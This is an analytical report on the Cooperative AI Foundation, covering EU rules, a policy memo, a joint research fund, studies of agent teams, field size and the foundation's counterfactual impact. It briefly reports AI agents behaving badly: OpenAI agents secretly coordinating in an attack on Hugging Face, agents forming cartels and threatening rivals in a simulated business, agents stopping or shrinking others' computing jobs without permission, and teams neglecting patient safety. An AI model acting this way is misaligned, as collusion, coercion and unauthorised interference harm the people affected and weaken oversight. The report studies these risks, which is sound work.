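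The European Commission released the final Code on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary for companies, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers duties that the chapter's chairs assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet.

The chapter applies to providers of AI models, not to the systems that others build with them. Companies should consider the software in which their model is likely to run, but each assesses only its own model. This approach is poorly suited to multi-agent risks, since a model can pass its assessment and still clash with another company's model.

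The rules on accidents fit multi-agent cases better. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company must report a serious incident even if its model contributed only indirectly, and it must describe the chain of events. It must report within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. If two companies' agents caused the disruption together, both companies would report it. The EU's AI Office would then have to combine the two accounts, because each company analyses only its own model's outputs.

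#### The SIPRI study

In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation gave the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) 373,000 kronor (roughly £29,000) to study how interactions between AI agents could threaten international peace and security. The foundation describes this as a scoping study, which maps a problem before a larger project. SIPRI was to raise awareness among security diplomats and help design possible further research on how countries should govern these risks together.

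This is a cheap way to reach people who would never read a machine learning paper, but its effects are hard to trace, because a diplomat who has heard of a risk may have no opportunity to act on it for years.

#### The 2026 memo

The foundation's broadest policy proposals came out of a workshop that it held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, at a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* reports that 40 experts took part. The resulting memo, summarised in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (September 2026), recommends action in five areas:

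- **Identify:** give agents standard IDs and keep registers of models, so that investigators can trace an action to whoever is responsible.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they fight, collude or give in to manipulation.
- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, since people may react too slowly.
- **Report:** share information about incidents before they spread.
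- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward responsible behaviour.

Ordinary rules, such as those for liability, may fail when many agents interact. Suppose the agents of several firms together cause a loss of 100, which any one firm could prevent by spending 30. If two firms share the liability equally, each faces a bill of 50 and has a good reason to prevent the loss. If ten firms share it, each faces a bill of only 10, so none will spend 30 to avoid it. A regulator could make one firm fully liable, but choosing that firm fairly would depend on the identification and reporting that the memo also recommends.

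The proposals continue the Cooperative AI Foundation's earlier policy positions. After its 2024 retreat, the foundation argued that developers should train agents to cooperate while reducing collusion, coercion and deception. In *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025*, its account of a policy meeting, the foundation called for monitoring groups of agents as well as individual ones. The five areas are still closer to a list of tasks than a set of rules, and most depend on companies or governments choosing to act.

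### The joint fund of 2026

On 11 June 2026, the foundation announced a research fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, Google DeepMind, and the British government research agency ARIA. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supports it. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply for up to $300,000 in the lower tier or up to $1 million in the higher one. The Cooperative AI Foundation invited proposals in four areas:

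- **Test environments:** realistic marketplaces, simulated societies and workflows that span several organisations.
- **The science of agent networks:** how groups of agents gain abilities, become unstable or fail.
- **Infrastructure:** whether systems for identity, reputation and commitment still work under attack.
- **Oversight and control:** ways to monitor large numbers of agents in use and limit the harm they do together.

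Applications closed on 9 August, and the partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. As of mid-November, the Cooperative AI Foundation had not listed any on its blog.

The fund supports work on problems between agents with different principals. Most groups of agents today work for a single principal, which can fix problems among them and has a motive to do so. If a company's own agents waste its money, the company can change their instructions or replace them. When agents from a hundred companies meet in an online marketplace, nobody controls them all, and a company whose agent harms the others may not bear the losses.

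The fund is far larger than anything the foundation had offered before. Its three research grants in 2024 totalled £657,000, or about $830,000, so a single grant in the higher tier could be worth more than all three combined. The full $10 million would be about twelve times that year's research grants and almost three times the total for the seventeen grants described by July 2025. The foundation could not have paid for it alone, since its reserves at the end of 2024 were only about $3.4 million.

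The comparison overstates the foundation's own growth, because the money comes from several partners and the announcement does not give their shares. The amount is also a maximum for a single call, with no promise of another. Google DeepMind and Google.org both belong to Google, which sells AI agents, so it matters how the partners handle proposals whose results might embarrass the company.

### Two studies from outside the foundation

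Two papers from autumn 2026, one on agents that share a goal and one on agents that serve different people, show that other groups now study the same problems. Both came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme and cite the foundation's 2025 report, but neither lists the foundation as a funder.

#### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

An earlier Anthropic study found that groups of agents reach more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent does. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one test, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

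The researchers made sure that no program could both save money and save lives, so the agents had to choose. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient across the group.

A team of one manager and eight programmers usually made worse choices than a single agent running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

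Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. The programmers kept to their own parts, and teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases, but the difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers allowed for those three behaviours. The explanation is plausible but not proven, partly because the language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome.

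Neither letting the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This also worked well for most models in a second test, where agents built a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones.

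Hammond and colleagues expected agents with a shared goal to work together better as their abilities improved. The sepsis results suggest the opposite, since the most capable model had the largest gap. But the same model had the smallest gap on the news recommender, at 3 points, so there is no clear trend. The study used only Anthropic's models, but it suggests that a company cannot predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent alone.

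#### One agent for each person

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents with different principals, the subject of the joint fund. They created 77 scenarios in which people share something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs, a single coordinator agent served everyone. In others, each person had their own agent, and the agents either could or could not message each other.

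The separate agents usually did worse. In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs than their shared budget could cover. The table shows the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

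Larger teams were less active. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the agents cooperated.

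Direct messages did not always help either. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents booked urgent patients and rebooked those they displaced in 81% of cases without direct messages, compared with 70% with them. Without messages, the agents could still share information through patients' notes.

Many of the failures look more like carelessness than selfishness. In one set of scenarios, agents placed a group food order or booking, and one person had a special request. The request was sent to the agent placing the order at least 94% of the time, but that agent saw it before ordering only 47–67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs that had failed with Opus 5, adding a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The request was met in 73% of runs with the rule, compared with 46% when the runs were repeated without it.

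At the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from about 70% to 95%, better than the coordinator's 84%. A good platform can therefore prevent a lot of harm without changing the agents' goals. These conflicts were fairly mild, though, and left room for compromise. Rival firms might not follow shared instructions, and would be even less likely to give one coordinator all their private plans.

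### A response or a narrowing

The simplest explanation for the Cooperative AI Foundation's new emphasis is that the technology changed. When the foundation published its report on multi-agent risks in February 2025, it acknowledged in *New Report* that most of the dangers had not yet emerged. Eighteen months later, its research strategist, Anderson, described several real incidents in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In one, OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated during an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face, and some of them justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing it.

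Anderson is cautious about drawing conclusions from this case, because OpenAI had switched off some of its monitoring for the tests that led to the attack, and the agents would probably not have found one another unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. But he also describes a trade-off in training. OpenAI believes that training agents to take direction from other agents made them more willing to defer to the group, but agents trained to resist manipulation have formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business. Research that only makes agents more cooperative, or only more independent, could therefore make one of these problems worse.

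A less favourable interpretation is that the foundation has narrowed its work and gives less attention to AI that helps people cooperate. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems, and none of the joint fund's four areas is about helping people reach agreement. The foundation's own grants had also begun to shift away from human cooperation. Three projects on the subject started in 2024, but the three 2025 grants that the foundation had described by July of that year were for work on coercion, spite and international security.

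The foundation's other activities fit this interpretation less well. None of the seven online seminars it lists for 2022 was mainly about democracy, but two of the fifteen it lists from June 2025 to November 2026 were, one by Manon Revel of Google DeepMind on deliberation and one by Michiel Bakker of MIT on democratic oversight. The foundation also helped pay for a nine-month project to build a test environment with simulated citizens. The 2025 retreat, the Seoul workshop on democracy and Audrey Tang's appointment as a trustee are further signs of a growing interest in democracy.

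The foundation has therefore widened its interests while directing most of its new research money towards safety. This division is reasonable if other funders will pay for tools that help people deliberate, but seminars and workshops cannot replace research grants for someone who wants to build and test one. The published record may also understate the foundation's support for this work, because in July 2025 the foundation had not yet described four of that year's seven grants.

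## How large the field is and how much the foundation caused

The size of the field depends heavily on what counts as cooperative AI. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was mainly about multi-agent safety. Yet Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and its researchers had built Melting Pot, the software used in the 2023 contest. The count missed Melting Pot because the search looked for safety terms in titles.

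The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) funds a small part of the research on interacting agents. Its share of the credit for the field's growth therefore also depends on how broadly the field is defined.

### Papers that use the name

The narrowest definition covers papers that use the term "cooperative AI" or cite *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. There appears to be no published yearly count of either. Subject headings are too broad to provide one, since Dafoe and colleagues filed *Open Problems* under "artificial intelligence" and "multiagent systems". The closest substitutes are the numbers of papers accepted at the first two workshops, 26 and 35, but those figures stop in 2021 and depend on how many papers the organisers chose to accept.

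A complete count would still need careful reading, because a search for "cooperative AI" would miss some researchers who study the same problems under the name of multi-agent safety. Citations are also a flawed measure because they rise with the size of AI research as a whole. If one AI paper in a thousand cites the 2020 paper and the number of AI papers doubles, the 2020 paper's yearly citations double too, even though researchers are no more interested in cooperation than before.

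### Papers on language-model agents

A broader definition includes any research on cooperation or safety among language-model agents, whatever it is called. No review covers all of this, but three cover parts of it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) collects papers on assistants that work for one person but affect other people. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026) covers groups of agents that write software, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers attacks on agents and defences against them.

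| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants that involve other people | 2 | 3 | 15 | 38 (to September) |
| Groups of agents that write code | 11 | 42 | 21 (to June) | – |
| Security of language-model agents | – | – | 31 | 22 (to April) |

The first row is the closest to cooperative AI, because an assistant that books a meeting or sends a message for its user can easily work against someone else's interests. The row has 58 papers, 53 of them from 2025 or 2026. That growth is very fast, but it started from almost nothing, and about half the papers are preprints.

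Research on code-writing agents grew earlier and then levelled off, with 42 papers in 2024 and 21 in the first half of 2025. Less formal publications on the subject continued to increase, from 6 in 2024 to 34 in 2025. Most of this work is outside cooperative AI because agents that write a program together usually act for the same principal.

The security figures exaggerate recent growth because the reviewers required preprints from before 2025 to have at least 20 citations but exempted newer ones, which had had little time to be cited. Only 18 of the papers from January 2025 onwards had reached 20 citations.

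Adding these rows together would not give the size of the field, because they overlap to an unknown extent and each reflects its reviewers' choice of search terms. They also don't cover 2020 and 2021, before the first language-model agents of this kind appeared.

### Full-time posts

Surveys of AI safety research give a third measure, the number of full-time posts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has a section on approaches that start from several agents instead of one. It estimates 10 posts for theory about how multiple AI systems behave and 10 to 15 for tools to test and align them. The total of 20 to 25 may count some people twice, because seven of the nine listed under tools are also listed under theory.

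The section has four more research areas, such as aligning AI with a social contract or with the values of different communities. All six together have 40 to 65 posts. By comparison, Shallow Review puts 100 to 200 posts in one branch of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers in that branch try to reverse-engineer a network into parts that people can understand.

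This survey is better at showing priorities within AI safety than at measuring cooperative AI. It names only some of the researchers in each area, and its lists for theory and tools leave out Yali Du and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who both run university groups working on cooperation. The estimates could also easily miss a researcher who studies bargaining between agents but does not consider it safety research.

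Change over time is also hard to measure. A 2022 survey, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, lists 5 to 10 positions at the Center on Long-Term Risk for basic research in game theory. That figure covers one organisation, while the 2025 figures cover research areas, so comparing them does not give a growth rate.

### Three tests of the foundation's effect

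A funder's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the funder, and only what happened can be observed. When choosing grants, the Cooperative AI Foundation tries to avoid funding work that would probably happen soon without its support. If a grant starts a project two years earlier than it would otherwise have begun, the grant's effect is a two-year head start, which may be valuable but is much less than the whole project.

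#### A laboratory with two funders

FOCAL, the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, began with $500,000 from the foundation and $3 million from the foundation's own donor. If $3 million was enough to open the laboratory, the foundation's effect is only what the extra $500,000 bought, such as a few more years of students' time. If the laboratory needed the full $3.5 million, it would not have opened without both contributions, so each funder could claim credit for all of it. Adding up funders' separate claims can therefore give more than 100% of the result.

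If the foundation had never existed, the donor could also have given Carnegie Mellon all $3.5 million directly, so the grant may have been essential even if the foundation was not.

The letters and budgets from 2021 would settle much of this, because they should show whether the donor's gift depended on the foundation's and what Vincent Conitzer planned to do with less money. His publications before and after he moved from Duke would show whether his research changed, but not which of the two gifts caused any change.

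#### Contests on existing software

Google DeepMind had built Melting Pot and Concordia for its own research, and other researchers could have used both without a contest. The foundation's effect is limited to what the contests added, such as new tests, a comparison of many teams' agents, and people who would not otherwise have tried the software.

One could measure the contest's effect on research by comparing Melting Pot with similar software that never had a contest. Suppose 20 papers a year used Melting Pot before the contest and 40 did afterwards, while papers using the other software rose from 10 to 15. At the same 50% growth rate, Melting Pot would have reached 30 papers, so the contest might explain the other 10. This works only if both would have grown at the same rate without the contest, which is doubtful if the organisers chose Melting Pot because it was already becoming popular.

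The best evidence of the foundation's effect on people would be what participants published before and after taking part. The foundation is more likely to have influenced someone who had not worked on cooperation before and still studies it two years later than an established researcher who entered a team. Even then, some newcomers may have entered because they had already decided to move into the field.

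#### A fellow who was already interested

If a PhD fellow planned to study cooperation before applying, the fellowship did not determine their subject, though it may have kept them in the field.

As with the summer school, the foundation could compare the people it chose with the strong applicants it turned away. In the first round, it chose 16 fellows and turned away about 29 strong applicants. Suppose that three years later 12 of the 16 fellows (75%) and 15 of the 29 others (52%) were still working on cooperation. The gap would be 23 percentage points, but with so few people the margin of error would be about 28 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Four cohorts of the same size would cut the margin to about 14 points.

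The foundation presumably gave fellowships to the applicants it thought most promising, who may have been the most likely to stay in the field anyway. More data would not remove this problem, but the foundation could solve it by drawing lots for the last few places among applicants whom its reviewers rate equally. Any later difference between the applicants who won and lost the draw would then come from the fellowship or from chance.

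### Growth that would have happened anyway

The main rival explanation for the field's growth is that language-model agents became widespread after 2023. Researchers had agents that could negotiate in ordinary language, and companies began to deploy them. This explanation fits the timing of the paper counts better than the foundation's history does, because the foundation made its first grants in 2021, but the number of papers on assistants that involve other people did not rise sharply until 2025.

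The number of papers on code-writing agents almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. The foundation probably did little to cause this, because it avoids commercially valuable work and has little interest in agents that share a goal. To show that the foundation increased the amount of research on cooperation, its supporters would need evidence that this research grew faster than research on language-model agents in general. None of the three reviews makes that comparison.

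Commercial interest has also grown quickly. The Linux Foundation, which hosts software projects that many companies share, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to develop common standards and tools for agents. The new foundation announced 97 new members in February 2026, for a total of 146 (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). Its members include American Express, JPMorgan Chase and other financial companies that use agents for tasks such as fraud detection, trading and risk assessment. Its seven working groups cover subjects close to cooperative AI, including identity and trust, and commerce between agents.

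Membership is a rough measure because it shows that companies want agents to work with one another's tools, but not that they are paying for research on conflict or collusion. Nalley also chairs the organisation's board and works for Amazon's cloud business. The new members joined after much of the growth in papers, so their arrival is better seen as another result of the spread of agents than as the cause of the research.

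The foundation's influence is more plausible under narrower definitions of the field. The 2025 survey of safety research lists it as a funder of three of the six multi-agent areas, including theory and tools. Research grants of around £1 million a year can make a large difference to a group of 20 to 25 posts, but not to the much larger number of people now working on language-model agents. The foundation may also have influenced what researchers study more than their number, since several later papers use the categories from its 2025 report on multi-agent risks.

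### Is the work still neglected?

In its strategy for 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation argued that only a tiny fraction of the world's AI research capacity went into understanding and improving interactions between AI systems. A subject may be small for good reasons, so to show that this one is neglected, the foundation also needs to show that useful work will go undone without charitable money.

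Delaney and colleagues give the best reasons to expect this. When a single AI system fails, people know which company to blame, so the company has a reputation to protect. When several companies' agents cause harm together, it may be unclear who is at fault, and regulators will find it harder to write effective rules. Companies might also have to test their agents together, which could mean revealing trade secrets or breaking competition law. Delaney and colleagues therefore list multi-agent safety among three areas that may progress slowly without outside funding. They did not assess how promising the research is, so their argument does not show that it is worth funding.

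More recent reviews suggest that much work remains. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) rates defences for individual language models as well established but work on the risks of interaction as largely exploratory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls for comparing groups of agents with single models on equal computing budgets, because a group may do better merely by using more computing power. Reviews nearly always call for more research, though, so this is fairly weak evidence of neglect.

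Researchers studied cooperation for decades before it had a place in AI safety. *A bibliometric study of research topics, collaboration and centrality* (2019) found 2,422 articles on the prisoner's dilemma alone, published between 1951 and 2018. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025), Emanuele La Malfa, Michael Wooldridge and six colleagues argue that much of the new research borrows the vocabulary of multi-agent systems but ignores the field's existing findings. If they are right, some of the money spent on new work would do more good if it paid for people to read and apply existing research.

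But older theory cannot replace experiments on current models. CoopEval, for example, showed that language models make poor use of one another's records, which nobody could have learned from the earlier literature.

The sceptics also argue that companies now have good reasons to pay for the rest. Delaney and colleagues partly agree, because agents that cooperate well are more useful to customers. They also expected the subject to become more relevant to companies as agents spread. Governments are paying attention too. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, comes with ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including multi-agent stability.

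Whether companies will pay for research depends on who suffers the harm. Suppose agents in an online marketplace sometimes set off a chain of failed orders that costs each of 50 firms 2 units, and research to prevent it would cost 20. No firm would fund it alone, but if all 50 split the cost, each would pay 0.4 to save 2. An industry body like the Agentic AI Foundation could organise that, but it would have no financial reason to fund research against price collusion, which makes money for its members.

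The claim of neglect is therefore weaker than it was in 2024 for problems that cost companies money, such as identity, security and failed coordination, but it is still strong for collusion and other harms to outsiders. The foundation's priorities partly match this difference. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Lewis Hammond named several promising areas at its 2026 summer school, including ways to detect and prevent collusion, and inequality between people with better and worse agents. Hammond also included multi-agent evaluations, where the case for charitable money is less clear because companies that sell agents have their own reasons to test them.
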